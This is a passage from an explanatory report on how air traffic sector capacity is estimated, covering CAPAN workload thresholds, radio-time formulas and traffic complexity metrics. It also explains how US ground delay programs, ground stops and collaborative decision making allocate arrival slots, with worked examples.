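| 0–17% | 0–10 minutes | Very light load |

The other 30% of the hour is for recuperation and for work that no particular event triggers, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. Russo explains that EUROCONTROL arrived at 70% during the first CAPAN studies. Its analysts adjusted the simulated tasks and compared the results with several real-time simulations, in which controllers handled artificial traffic. The threshold therefore fits this list of tasks, and 70% would no longer mark the same level of effort if analysts added a timed task for watching the screen.

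CAPAN can only add up the time tasks take, but controllers find some minutes of work harder than others. To help account for this, at least two active controllers from each centre or unit take part in the study, generally alongside two simulation experts. The controllers correct the simulated routes and task times and check the preliminary results. ICAO considers their involvement essential, though it makes the process long and complex.

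### Simulated and declared values at Maastricht

A provider may declare a different capacity from the one a simulation gives. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) compared declared and simulated capacities for 14 sectors of the Maastricht centre, which controls high-level traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. The simulations used the traffic of 4 July 2001.

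CAPAN gave two estimates for each sector. The peak method uses only the hour with the most work. Analysts add flights of the same kind to that hour, or remove flights from it, until the workload is at the 70% threshold. The number of flights then in the hour is the capacity. The regression method uses the curve described above, which averages over the whole day. It usually gives a higher capacity because the busiest hour tends to have the most complicated traffic.

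Flynn and colleagues considered the regression estimates too optimistic, because easy and difficult hours count equally towards the curve but a controller has to be ready for the difficult ones. In one sector, EDYYMNS, hours with a workload between 50% and 55% contained from 29 to 51 flights. They tried two "pessimistic" corrections. One discards every hour that was easier than the curve predicts and fits a new curve to the rest. The other keeps only the three lowest traffic counts at each level of workload, so that the new curve follows the cases where a few flights caused a lot of work.

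The table gives the results for six of the sectors, in entries per hour:

| Sector | Peak method | Regression | Without the easier hours | Lowest counts only | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDYCOHI | 42 | 49 | 43 | 44 | 33 |
| EBMALNL | 45 | 51 | 47 | 45 | 40 |
| EDYCOLO | 38 | 44 | 41 | 40 | 37 |
| EDYYRHR | 45 | 45 | 42 | 41 | 45 |
| EDYYMNS | 44 | 51 | 47 | 42 | 45 |
| EBMAWSL | 45 | 50 | 47 | 46 | 50 |

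Twelve of the 14 sectors have a declared capacity in the comparison. The peak method produced a higher figure than the declared one in seven of them, a lower figure in four and the same figure in one. For example, it produced a capacity of 42 flights an hour for EDYCOHI, where the provider declared 33, and 45 for EBMAWSL, where the provider declared 50.

Across the twelve sectors, the ordinary regression differed from the declared values by an average of 5.3 flights an hour. Leaving out the easier hours reduced the difference to 3.3, and using only the lowest counts reduced it to 3.6. But the peak method was off by only 3.1 without any correction, so the corrections mainly repaired a weakness of the regression and were no better than the estimate CAPAN already had. The paper also notes that the lowest counts may come from situations too rare to plan for, and suggests averaging the two corrected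 figures.

A close match with the provider's declared value is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because the declared value may itself be too high or too low. Flynn and colleagues do not explain the gap for each sector, but several causes are likely.

One is that the simulated task times may not suit the sector. The authors also tested a shortcut with standard durations, which adds up an hour's work in seconds:

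workload = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × climbs and descents

An hour with 35 flights, 8 crossing conflicts, 6 other conflicts and 20 climbs or descents produces 2,425 seconds of work, just below the limit of 2,520 (42 minutes). Two more crossing conflicts between the same aircraft raise the total to 2,565 and overload the sector. For EDYCOHI, a regression based on this shortcut gave 54 flights an hour, even further from the declared 33. The paper concluded that the standard durations were wrong for sectors where the estimate was much too high or too low.

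Light traffic can also distort the result. If the simulated day has few busy hours, the curve is nearly straight, and analysts have to extend it to traffic levels they have not tested. The estimated capacity is then likely to be too high.

Finally, a provider may consider things the simulation leaves out, such as whether the next sector can accept the traffic. It may also have financial reasons to declare a high or low figure. All the estimates for EDYCOHI are between 42 and 54, so either the task model missed something that made the sector hard to work, or the provider was cautious.

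### Counting radio time in Brazil and Saudi Arabia

Brazil and Saudi Arabia use a formula that needs no simulation:

N = availability × time in sector ÷ (messages per aircraft × length of a message)

N is the number of aircraft that one controller can handle at the same time, so the result is an occupancy count. Availability is a share of the controller's time, usually 60% where the controller has radar or similar surveillance and 40% where there is none. In ICAO's example, an aircraft spends 12 minutes (720 seconds) in the sector and exchanges 6 messages of 9 seconds each with the controller:

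N = 0.6 × 720 ÷ (6 × 9) = 432 ÷ 54 = 8

Each aircraft needs 54 seconds of radio time while it is in the sector, and the controller has 432 seconds available in that period, enough for eight aircraft. Without radar, the controller's availability falls to 40% and the sector's capacity falls to five. If bad weather raises the number of messages per aircraft from six to eight, the capacity with radar falls to six.

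If a sector holds eight aircraft at a time and each stays 12 minutes, Little's law gives 40 entries an hour. At 54 seconds of radio messages per aircraft, that is 36 minutes, or 60% of the hour. ICAO defines availability as the time a controller has for planning how to keep aircraft apart, but the calculation counts all of it as radio time. In effect, the formula limits radio time to 60% of the hour and leaves 40% for everything else, including thinking, updating flight strips and coordinating with other sectors.

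Radio messages are easy to count and time. The guidance on the Saudi method recommends at least 25 observations of each quantity during peak traffic, from as many controllers as possible, so that a few unusually fast or slow talkers do not skew the averages. The result is still sensitive to small errors. If the average message lasts 10 seconds instead of 9, the formula gives 7.2 aircraft and the sector's capacity falls by one aircraft.

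The formula also works only if the time a controller spends talking is a good guide to the rest of the work. Suppose controllers send three of the six messages as text over a data link. Radio time per aircraft halves, so the formula doubles the capacity to 16. But the controller still has to write the text messages and find the same conflicts, so doubling the traffic would not be safe.

Both countries therefore use the result only as a starting point. Saudi Arabia has a group of experts confirm it. Brazil has calculated values for all its sectors and their combinations, and then adjusts them for the main traffic flows, the sector's complexity and the capacities of neighbouring sectors.

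### Comparing thresholds of 60%, 70% and 90%

In the FAA's current model, a sector is full when work takes up 90% of the controller's time, compared with 70% in CAPAN and 60% in Brazil and Saudi Arabia. These percentages refer to different work, so they don't show that American controllers have far less slack.

| Method | Work that counts towards the limit | Threshold | Equivalent in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
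| Brazil and Saudi Arabia | Radio messages | 60% with radar | 36 minutes |
| CAPAN | Timed tasks, but not general monitoring of the screen | 70% | 42 minutes |
| FAA | Timed tasks, including scanning the display | 90% | 54 minutes |

Suppose a controller spends 36 minutes of an hour on the radio, 6 minutes on other timed tasks and 12 minutes scanning the screen. The radio messages alone reach the 60% limit. Adding the other timed tasks brings the total to 42 minutes, which is CAPAN's limit, and adding the scanning brings it to 54 minutes, which is the FAA's. The same hour of work reaches all three limits because each method counts different tasks. In practice the limits will rarely coincide like this, and the methods also allow different times for a task. The FAA measures over 15 minutes and CAPAN over an hour, so a short burst of work can exceed the FAA's limit while the hourly average stays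 well below 90%.

The FAA gives a different reason for its higher figure. ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from a workshop, includes replies by Vern Payne, who spoke about the American method. He said that the FAA's highly automated systems relieve controllers of duties such as coordinating flight plans, which leaves them more time to keep aircraft apart. This is a good reason to go above 60% in the Brazilian formula, where the uncounted 40% has to cover coordination and paperwork. It explains the difference from CAPAN less convincingly, because CAPAN already counts those tasks, so automation would shorten its list of tasks and raise the capacity without any change in the threshold.

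The thresholds are less well supported than the task times, because analysts can time a radio call but cannot use a stopwatch to find the point at which a controller has too much to do. EUROCONTROL at least compared its 70% threshold with simulations in which controllers took part, and Flynn and colleagues also mention an operational trial. Payne said the FAA's 90% threshold came from statistical analysis of types of operation and from the sophistication of its automation, but he gave no figures. He also said the FAA's older figure of 36 seconds per aircraft came from observers with stopwatches, which conflicts with the derivation in ICAO's guidance.

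According to Payne, most workload models assume a controller of average experience. On the day, the supervisor, who knows the people on shift, works out with the flow managers whether the team can handle the declared capacity.

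## Measuring traffic complexity when a count of aircraft misleads

Ten aircraft can be easy or hard to control. Suppose ten airliners cruise through a sector at 35,000 feet in one stream, 12 miles apart and at the same speed. The controller answers each aircraft's first call, later hands it to the next controller, and occasionally checks the spacing in between. Of the 45 possible pairs, only the nine pairs of neighbours could get too close, and they will not while their speeds stay equal.

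Now suppose that three of the ten are climbing out of an airport below, three are descending towards it, and four are cruising across the sector on different headings. Any of the 45 pairs might meet. The controller has to judge how high each climbing aircraft will be when it reaches another's path, and clear six aircraft to new heights. By the standard task times that Flynn and colleagues tried out at Maastricht, the stream would take 430 seconds of work, at 43 seconds a flight. If the mixed group produces three crossing conflicts, it would take 730 seconds (430 + 3 × 70 + 6 × 15), although the aircraft count is still 10.

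Traffic complexity means the features that make the same number of aircraft harder to handle. Histon, Aigoin and colleagues (2001), in *Introducing Structural Considerations into Complexity Metrics*, watched and interviewed controllers to identify these features, and concluded that standard flows and groupings make it easier to predict where the traffic is going. A controller can follow the stream in the example as one object, but has to follow the mixed aircraft one by one.

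### NASA's dynamic density

American interest in measuring complexity grew out of "free flight", a 1990s plan to give pilots more freedom over their routes. Its planners wanted a way to recognise traffic so complex that controllers had to take back central control. They called the measure dynamic density. *Dynamic Density* (Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues, 1998) describes a version developed at NASA.

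They asked five current or former controllers what made traffic difficult, and kept the factors that a computer could work out from radar tracks and flight data as the traffic moved. The score is a weighted sum of the number of aircraft in the sector and eight further counts, which the software updates every two minutes:

| Aircraft counted | Weight fitted to controllers' activity | Weight from survey of controllers |
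|---|---|---|
| In the sector | 0.79 | 1.00 (assumed) |
| Turned by more than 15 degrees | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Changed speed by more than 10 knots or Mach 0.02 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| Changed height by more than 750 feet | 0.88 | 2.94 |
| Within 5 miles of the nearest other aircraft | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| 5 to 10 miles from the nearest other aircraft | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| Predicted conflict, now 0 to 25 miles apart | 0.10 | 4.00 |
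| Predicted conflict, now 25 to 40 miles apart | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| Predicted conflict, now 40 to 70 miles apart | 1.85 | 2.11 |

To fit the weights, the researchers needed to measure workload without disturbing anyone. Observers sat behind the radar controllers of four high-altitude sectors at Denver's centre for 24.5 hours and used laptops to log the controllers' visible actions, such as radio exchanges and changes to the display. The researchers used the number of actions in each two-minute interval as a proxy for workload.

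Even with every weight set to 1, the score accounted for 55% of the variation in activity, compared with 33% for the aircraft count alone. In one session the count barely correlated with activity (0.16), while the score's correlation was 0.67. The researchers then fitted weights by regression on 364 intervals and tested them on the other 365. In that test, the fitted weights gave a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for equal weights and 0.65 for weights from a survey of 65 controllers. Most of the improvement over the aircraft count therefore came from including the extra factors, and the exact weights mattered much less.

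The final equation leaves out speed changes and the closest conflicts, whose fitted weights were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ten aircraft in one stream score 7.9. Suppose that in the same two minutes six of the mixed ten change height, one turns, and two are 30 miles apart and heading for a conflict. The mixed ten then score 19.1 (7.9 + 6 × 0.88 + 2.17 + 2 × 1.85). The score has no unit and the published equation has no constant term, so 19.1 does not mean two and a half times as much work as 7.9.

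The fitted weights also show the drawbacks of using visible activity as the target. Controllers rated a conflict less than 25 miles away as the most demanding item in the survey, but such conflicts were too rare to affect the regression. Turns received the largest weight, which Laudeman and colleagues attribute to controllers turning many arrivals towards their entry points. Controllers instruct aircraft to turn by radio, and the observers counted those exchanges as activity, so the score partly measured the results of the work it was meant to predict. It also missed work that did not show on the radar, such as answering the requests for turbulence reports that nearly every pilot made in bad weather.

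### Testing complexity against controllers' ratings

The FAA and NASA next asked controllers directly how hard the traffic was. Kopardekar and Magyarits reported the results in 2002 in a paper also titled *Dynamic Density*. At four centres (Atlanta, Cleveland, Denver and Fort Worth), 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of real traffic and rated its complexity from 1 to 7 every two minutes. They gave more than 6,400 ratings, covering 72 half-hour samples from 36 sectors.

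The researchers compared four sets of complexity factors, including Laudeman's, and an equation that drew on all of them. They fitted the equations to 60 of the samples and kept 12 for testing. The combined equation did best. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.624, compared with 0.479 for the aircraft count. In the test samples, the combined equation came within one point of the rating in 678 of the 875 cases with data, or 77%. The paper reports 62.7% because it counts cases with missing data as misses.

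The equation fitted worst at Cleveland. Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009), in *Airspace Complexity Measurement*, went back to that centre's airspace with a simulation in which six of its controllers handled live traffic and rated it every five minutes. The table compares how much of the variation each approach explained:

| Study | Measure of workload | Aircraft count alone | With complexity factors |
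|---|---|---|---|
| Laudeman and colleagues, Denver | Logged actions | 33% | 55% |
| Kopardekar and Magyarits, four centres | Ratings of replays | 23% | 39% |
| The same study, Cleveland only | Ratings of replays | 13% | 32% |
| Kopardekar and colleagues, Cleveland | Ratings while controlling | 46% | 69% |

Complexity factors add 16 to 23 percentage points to the share explained in every row. The share explained by the count varies much more, and at Cleveland it more than tripled between the two studies. Kopardekar and colleagues suggest that better position data contributed to the increase, or that controllers judge traffic differently when they are responsible for it. A poor result for the count may therefore be partly due to how researchers collected the ratings.

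Flow managers need to know about difficult traffic an hour or two ahead, so Kopardekar and Magyarits also calculated the factors from forecasts made up to 120 minutes early. With these forecasts, the original equation performed worst of the models they compared. They fitted a new equation that included look-ahead time as a factor. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.633, compared with 0.411 for the predicted count. Its average error stayed at about 1.1 points up to 120 minutes ahead, while the raw predicted count varied considerably with look-ahead time.

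That steadiness probably comes at a price, which is easiest to see in the two equations for the count alone:

rating from the actual count = 1.970 + 0.165 × aircraft

rating from the predicted count = 2.481 + 0.110 × aircraft

For 25 aircraft, the upper equation gives a rating of 6.1 and the lower one 5.2. Forecasts are unreliable, so the regression gives each predicted aircraft only two-thirds of the weight and pulls the result towards the middle of the scale. The complexity equation for forecasts presumably does the same. Pulling ratings towards the middle keeps the average error small, but flow managers most need a warning when the rating is going to be extreme.

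### The Lincoln Laboratory model

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began with the controller's time and asked how each type of work grows with traffic. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, sort the tasks into four groups:

- Background work, such as setting up displays and studying weather forecasts, takes a fixed share of the time however many aircraft there are.
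- Hand-off work comes once per aircraft and includes accepting it, answering its first call and reading its flight plan.
- Recurring work, such as scanning the traffic and checking that aircraft are following their clearances, continues for as long as each aircraft stays.
- Conflict work consists of spotting pairs of aircraft that will come too close, separating them and returning them to their routes.

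The share of the controllers' time in use, G, is the sum of the four:

G = b + tN/T + rN/P + cBN²/Q

Here N is the number of aircraft in the sector and b is the share for background work. A hand-off takes t seconds and an aircraft stays for T seconds on average. Each aircraft needs r seconds of recurring work every P seconds, and resolving a conflict takes c seconds. Q is the sector's volume. B is twice the horizontal separation distance, times the vertical separation distance, times the average speed at which aircraft approach each other.

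Relative to the others, each aircraft sweeps out a tunnel twice the horizontal distance wide and twice the vertical distance high. The denser the traffic, the more often another aircraft lies in that tunnel. The square arises because there are N tunnels and the density is N/Q, so the number of encounters grows with N²/Q. The formula halves this so that each pair counts once.

The 2007 paper illustrates the model with a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles that aircraft take 20 minutes to cross. Background work takes 10% of the time, a hand-off 15 seconds and a conflict 50 seconds, and each aircraft needs 2 seconds of recurring work every 5 minutes. With separation distances of 7 miles and 1,000 feet and a closing speed of 440 knots, the equation gives these shares of the controllers' time:

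| Aircraft in sector | Background | Hand-offs | Recurring | Conflicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 9% | 34% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 36% | 77% |
| 17 | 10% | 21% | 11% | 41% | 83% |

The model treats a sector as full at 80%, the level at which controllers in earlier simulations said they could take no more. This sector can therefore hold 16 aircraft. When traffic doubles from 8 to 16 aircraft, hand-off work also doubles, but conflict work quadruples.

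A sector's shape also affects its capacity, because aircraft stay longer in a sector that stretches along their route, which makes hand-offs less frequent. Of two real sectors of roughly 10,000 cubic miles, the one about 170 miles long has a modelled capacity of 16.3 aircraft, while the one about 80 miles long has a modelled capacity of 12.9.

### What the model found in American sectors

Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, fitted the model to the whole of the United States. They took the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of 20 control centres, 9,170 sector-days in all, and found the highest number of aircraft in each sector at any moment. They fixed background work at 10% and the recurring interval at 600 seconds. The best fit gave these values:

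- 14 seconds for a hand-off
- 9 seconds for each round of recurring work
- 1.6 nautical miles of separation lost while the controller resolves a conflict, or about 13 seconds at the earlier closing speed of 440 knots
- 1.6 for the greatest vertical distance that counts as a conflict (the paper gives the unit as nautical miles, but thousands of feet would fit the separation rules far better)

On 94.95% of the sector-days, the peak count did not exceed the model's capacity. The researchers had tuned the fitting procedure to reach about that percentage, so it is not independent evidence of accuracy. A comparison with a model of hand-offs alone is more informative. The full model's capacity was on average 5.6 aircraft above the day's peak and matched it exactly 415 times, while the hand-off model had an average gap of 17 aircraft and 47 exact matches.

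Counting only hand-offs gives a good enough estimate of workload in medium-sized sectors, where they make up most of the work. Welch and his co-authors interpret the FAA's old allowance of 36 seconds per aircraft as hand-off time. The old formula therefore leaves out the conflict work that crowding adds in a very small sector. If the 16 aircraft in the example flew in half the volume with the same crossing time, conflict work would rise from 36% of the controllers' time to 72%.

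Aircraft take longer to cross a very large sector, so hand-offs are less frequent, and the old formula without its cap would allow 67 aircraft if each stayed 40 minutes. But the controller has to keep checking every aircraft for as long as it stays. With the 2013 values, hand-offs and this recurring work alone would reach an 80% limit at about 34 aircraft, even if no two ever came into conflict. The full model's hourly flow is about 50 aircraft in sectors of 2,000 cubic miles, peaks at about 120 in sectors of 5,000, and falls to about 70 in sectors of 80,000.

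The model is better at estimating total capacity than at estimating how much work each task creates. Welch and colleagues found that quite different combinations of task times fitted almost equally well. Switching from one combination to another changed average capacity by only 2%, but cut estimated conflict work by 34% and raised estimated hand-off work by 24%. Anyone using the model to decide whether to automate hand-offs or conflict detection could therefore get a different answer from each combination. The traffic peaks are also an imperfect guide to capacity, because many sectors were never full and flow managers were already using the FAA's alert values to limit traffic.

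### EUROCONTROL's score and learned models

EUROCONTROL uses complexity to compare air navigation providers. PRU's *Traffic Complexity Score Dataset*, from the organisation's Performance Review Unit, divides the airspace into cells 20 miles square and 3,000 feet high. Two aircraft in the same cell at the same time count as an interaction. The score is the product of two parts:

- Adjusted density is the number of minutes of interaction per flight-hour.
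- The structural index adds up the shares of interaction time in which the two aircraft have different headings, are climbing or descending relative to each other, or fly at different speeds.

PRU's sample values are 89.4 flight-hours and 9.4 hours of interactions, which give an adjusted density of 6.3 minutes per flight-hour. Of the interaction time, 5.8 hours involve different headings, 1.0 hour a climb or descent, and 1.5 hours different speeds. The structural index is therefore 0.88 (8.3 ÷ 9.4), and the complexity score is 5.6 minutes per flight-hour (6.3 × 0.88). Ten level aircraft in one stream at equal speed would score zero because, although they may share cells, they do not differ in heading, vertical movement or speed.

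Controllers still have work when the score is zero, since each aircraft has to check in and out. The score is useful for comparing one provider's traffic with another's over a day or a year, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular controller can accept one more flight at 10:15.

Machine learning can avoid the need for a fixed formula. Kopardekar and Magyarits already planned to try neural networks, which can learn that a combination of factors is harder to handle than the factors taken separately. More recently, De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2025), in *Data underlying the publication*, released data from a study of what makes an individual flight complex for en-route controllers. Unlike a score for the whole sector, a measure of each flight's complexity could help a flow manager choose which flight to move.

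A learned model still needs examples of workload, and the available ones have the weaknesses already described. Logged actions don't capture controllers' thinking, ratings depend on how researchers collect them, and traffic peaks reflect the limits in force at the time. Values set by flow managers, as in the Bordeaux study, reflect local judgement.

### Why flow managers still count aircraft

More than two decades after NASA published its first version of dynamic density, the FAA's alerts still compare an aircraft count with a threshold. *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management* (Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke, 2003) gives a practical reason. A traffic manager can fix a sector that is three aircraft over its limit by removing three flights, but a complexity score that is too high does not by itself show what to change.

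The weights can even have the wrong sign. In the 2009 Cleveland equation, each aircraft adds 0.32 to the predicted rating, but each climbing aircraft also subtracts 0.52. Taken literally, one more climbing aircraft would make the sector 0.2 points easier if nothing else changed. Such weights can arise when many of the factors overlap, and the equation may still predict well overall. But an airline whose flight was delayed because of the equation could reasonably object. A count of aircraft is easier for a control centre, a flow manager and an airline to agree on, because anyone can check it.

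Counts also need less precise forecasts. An aircraft flying at 450 knots and running a minute late is 7.5 nautical miles behind its predicted position. It will usually still be in the sector, so the count stays the same, but a predicted conflict may have disappeared or a new one appeared. Even so, Kopardekar and Magyarits found that raw predicted counts were unsteady. Some complexity measures are less sensitive to forecast errors than others. Masalonis and colleagues screened 41 measures for predictability, among other qualities, and kept 12, several of which smooth out differences in exactly when a problem occurs.

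In interviews, eight traffic managers at Kansas City and Indianapolis rated the predicted peak count at 4.63 for importance on a scale of 1 to 5, the same as severe weather. Traffic merging or crossing at the same height scored 4.50. Some managers disliked a display that split workload into four bars, partly because they were used to a single number. Others thought it would help them decide whether an alerted sector was "really red". The sample is small, but the answers suggest using complexity as a second check after the count has raised an alert.

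Flow managers can also account for complexity while still counting aircraft, if the limit is lower for sectors where the same number means more work. NASA's *Operational Assessment of Controller Complexity, Phase I*, a research proposal, describes centres adjusting alert values for a sector's shape, its mix of traffic and how much of that traffic is climbing or descending. Miami Center's locally adjusted limits appear to be an example. EUROCONTROL's CAPAN simulations and the FAA's current sorting of traffic into types build complexity into the limit more formally.

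In *Simplified Dynamic Density Based Capacity Estimation*, Lai and Zelinski (2009) used a seven-part complexity score to calculate both fixed limits and limits that varied with the traffic. They reported that, in simulations, these limits produced less delay and more throughput than the FAA's old formula. But any higher limit reduces delay, whether or not controllers can handle the extra flights, so less delay alone doesn't show that the new limits were better.

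A fixed threshold cannot account for day-to-day changes in a sector's traffic. Flow managers could vary the threshold with the traffic, but they would again have to forecast climbs and crossings hours ahead.

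## Holding flights on the ground in the United States

A ground delay program gives each flight bound for a crowded airport a later departure time, so that arrivals match the rate the airport can accept. That rate depends mainly on runways and weather, not on a sector's alert value. The FAA also uses this method for crowded blocks of airspace, through airspace flow programs.

### From holding patterns to the gate

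In the 1960s, flights to a crowded airport often took off when they were ready and circled near the destination until they could land, burning fuel and adding to controllers' work. *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, an FAA history by Kraus and Hubbard, traces the idea of holding flights on the ground instead to Delos Rentzel, who ran the FAA's predecessor. He warned in 1949 that jets would have too little spare fuel to circle as propeller airliners did. He wanted every aircraft to have a reserved landing time before it took off, and expected the system to take ten years.

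From 15 January 1969, controllers kept New York-bound flights at their departure airports whenever the forecast delay exceeded an hour. Total delay hardly changed, because holding flights on the ground did not increase the number that New York could land. But time in holding patterns fell to an hour or less, and traffic bound elsewhere could cross the area more easily.

The FAA extended the practice in the 1970s. Quota Flow, introduced in 1973, let the holding patterns near an airport fill up and then set an hourly quota for further arrivals. Fuel Advisory Delay followed in 1974, first for Chicago and Denver. It kept aircraft parked with their engines off until their expected further delay was about 30 minutes or less.

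On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the FAA's 17,272 controllers went on strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the NTSB, the US transport safety board. The FAA had expected a walkout since 1978 and had used the time to improve its central flow facility and brief controllers and airlines. American flow control was already twelve years old, but the strike made the whole country depend on it. Ron Taylor, president of what remained of the strikers' union, gave a different account in AIN's *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (2006), saying that flow control began during the strike and that today's gate holds are a legacy of the strike.

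The FAA's strike plan, Flow Control 50, required airlines to cancel about half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. En route, the remaining controllers kept aircraft up to 30 miles apart and held flights on the ground to preserve those gaps. With two-thirds of their colleagues gone, they could not also have managed large stacks of circling aircraft. The NTSB found that the system could still carry 75 to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedule. The FAA (2025) ordered airlines to cut flights again in November 2025, this time by 10%.

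### Running a ground delay program

A ground delay program starts from the airport's acceptance rate, the number of landings it can take in an hour given the day's runways, weather and navigation equipment. In an example from *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, a guide by the business aviation trade association NBAA, 47 flights are due at Newark in an hour when it can accept only 32. The Command Center discusses the rate with the affected control facilities and airlines, then decides whether to run a program. For Newark, it sets a rate of 34 an hour, rising to 38 three hours later as conditions improve.

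The software then turns the rate into a list of arrival slots, one every two minutes at 30 landings an hour. In a method called rationing by schedule, the software takes flights in the order of their original scheduled arrival times and gives each one the first free slot it can meet. It subtracts the flying time from the slot time to get the departure time, so a flight with an 18:20 slot and a 95-minute flight time has to leave at 16:45. NBAA gives the tolerance as five minutes either way.

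Some flights are exempt from the delay. Aircraft already in the air cannot wait at a gate, and managers can also limit the program to departures within a certain distance or from certain control centres. A flight from five hours away would have to take its delay more than five hours before landing, when the weather forecast is still unreliable. If the fog then lifts early, a nearby flight still at the gate can leave at once, but the distant one has already lost the time. Exempt flights still use landing capacity, so the other flights take all of the delay.

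The list of flights is also incomplete, because some operators file their plans after the program has begun. The software reserves a few slots for these flights, based on past demand. Under rules in use since 2011, a late-filing flight first receives the average delay of the flights due in the same quarter-hour, and then waits for the next open reserve slot.

Once a flight has an assigned departure time, it should not receive further delay except for approved spacing measures, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. If a flight was delayed at the departure airport, the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), an earlier edition of the agency's standing orders, let a control tower with the right software request a later time itself. If the software offered a time about two hours later or more, the tower had to ask the Command Center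 for a better one. An operator could also arrange to land at another airport on the way and wait out the delay there.

Managers can change the rate, extend the program or cancel it. If fog lasts longer than expected and they do not extend the program, flights scheduled to arrive after its planned end will arrive on time, together with the delayed ones. Releasing all the waiting flights at once can also create a new peak, so the Command Center has to agree on a release plan with the facilities and airlines before canceling.

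### Ground stops

A ground stop is faster and cruder. It assigns no departure times, and flights that meet its criteria stay on the ground until whoever ordered the stop releases them. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* gives the examples of all departures to San Francisco and all flights that would enter a particular sector. A stop overrides every other flow measure, so a flight has to wait even if its assigned departure time has arrived.

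The FAA uses ground stops for sudden problems, such as an accident on a runway, a control facility that cannot operate or a sector close to saturation. A facility can stop flights within its own area if it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. It must tell the Command Center beforehand, although the FAA's *JO 7210.3EE* (2025) lets it report afterwards if there is no time. The Command Center orders wider stops, but it must first consider less restrictive measures.

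### Why airlines kept delays to themselves

The FAA automated its ground delay programs in 1985 with software called Grover-Jack. The software ordered flights by their latest estimated arrival time, which penalised any airline that reported a delay (Ball, Hoffman and Vossen, *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, 2002).

Suppose a program is delaying every flight by 40 minutes, and a flight due at 17:00 needs a 40-minute repair. If the airline doesn't report the repair, the flight gets a slot at 17:40, which it can just meet. If the airline does report it, the software treats the flight as due at 17:40 and gives it a slot at 18:20, which doubles the delay to 80 minutes.

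An airline that reported a cancellation lost the slot. Airlines therefore had good reason not to report cancellations, and slots went unused while other flights waited. Kraus and Hubbard describe Grover-Jack as working from published timetables, which would not penalize a delay in the same way, but they agree that Grover-Jack discouraged accurate reporting.

Collaborative decision making grew out of experiments that began in 1993, in which airlines sent the FAA live changes to their schedules. It gave the FAA and the airlines the same information about demand. Under its new rules, the FAA divides the slots among the airlines, each airline decides which of its flights will use them, and the FAA then fills any slots left empty.

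Rationing by schedule assigns slots by original arrival time, so reporting a delay no longer moves a flight down the list. The slots belong to the airlines, so an airline can use substitution to give an early slot to a flight with many connecting passengers and a later one to a flight for which delay matters less. If an airline cancels a flight and has no other that can use the slot, compression exchanges it for a later slot that the airline can use.

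### A worked example with six flights

Suppose bad weather limits an airport to one landing every ten minutes, and airlines K, L and M have six flights due between 17:00 and 17:25. No flight can arrive before its scheduled time. After the FAA rations the slots, airline K cancels its second flight, K2.

| Flight | Scheduled arrival | Slot after rationing | Delay (minutes) | Slot after compression | Delay (minutes) |
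|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 17:00 | 17:00 | 0 | 17:00 | 0 |
| L1 | 17:05 | 17:10 | 5 | 17:10 | 5 |
| K2 | 17:10 | 17:20 | 10 | cancelled | – |
| M1 | 17:15 | 17:30 | 15 | 17:20 | 5 |
| L2 | 17:20 | 17:40 | 20 | 17:40 | 20 |
| K3 | 17:25 | 17:50 | 25 | 17:30 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **75** | | **35** |

The cancellation opens the 17:20 slot, which still belongs to airline K. The software looks first for another K flight to fill it, but K3 cannot arrive until 17:25. If K3 had been due five minutes earlier, airline K could have moved it into the slot by substitution.

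The software next looks for the first flight of any other airline that can use the slot. It finds M1 and moves it up from 17:30. In return, airline K receives M1's old slot, which K3 can use, so K3 moves up from 17:50. The 17:50 slot stays empty because no flight is left to fill it.

The cancellation alone would have reduced the total delay from 75 minutes to 65, because K2 no longer flies. Compression removes another 30 minutes, cutting K3's delay by 20 and M1's by 10, while L2 keeps its slot.

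The FAA could instead have moved every later flight up by one slot. M1 would then wait 5 minutes, L2 10 and K3 15, and the total would still be 35 minutes. Ball and colleagues prove that every assignment with the lowest total delay fills the same slots, so the FAA can choose who benefits. Compression delays K3 ten minutes less than this simple method would, and L2 longer, which rewards the airline that reported its cancellation. An airline gains only if it has a later flight to move up, so airline M would have gained nothing by cancelling M1, its only flight.

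### What the trials measured

In 1994, simulated ground delay programs involving flow controllers and airlines reduced assigned delay by 10 to 40%. Live trials started at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998 and reached all US airports that September. Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000) measured the results in *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*. Two of the five authors worked for the FAA and two for Metron, whose aviation business developed the software.

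The clearest improvement was in reports of cancellations. At one of the trial airports, the FAA learned of a cancellation an average of 48 minutes before the flight's scheduled departure when it had the airlines' own messages. With the old system alone, it would have learned 29 minutes after. This average gain of 77 minutes rests on an assumption that favors the old system, that it would have counted a missing flight as canceled as soon as its departure time passed. With a more realistic wait of two hours, the average gain was 93 minutes.

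Predictions of departure times improved less. On days with a ground delay program, the average error over the six hours before departure fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999 at San Francisco, and from 25.5 to 22.3 at Newark. The error had started to fall before the trials, though airlines had by then been sending data for several months.

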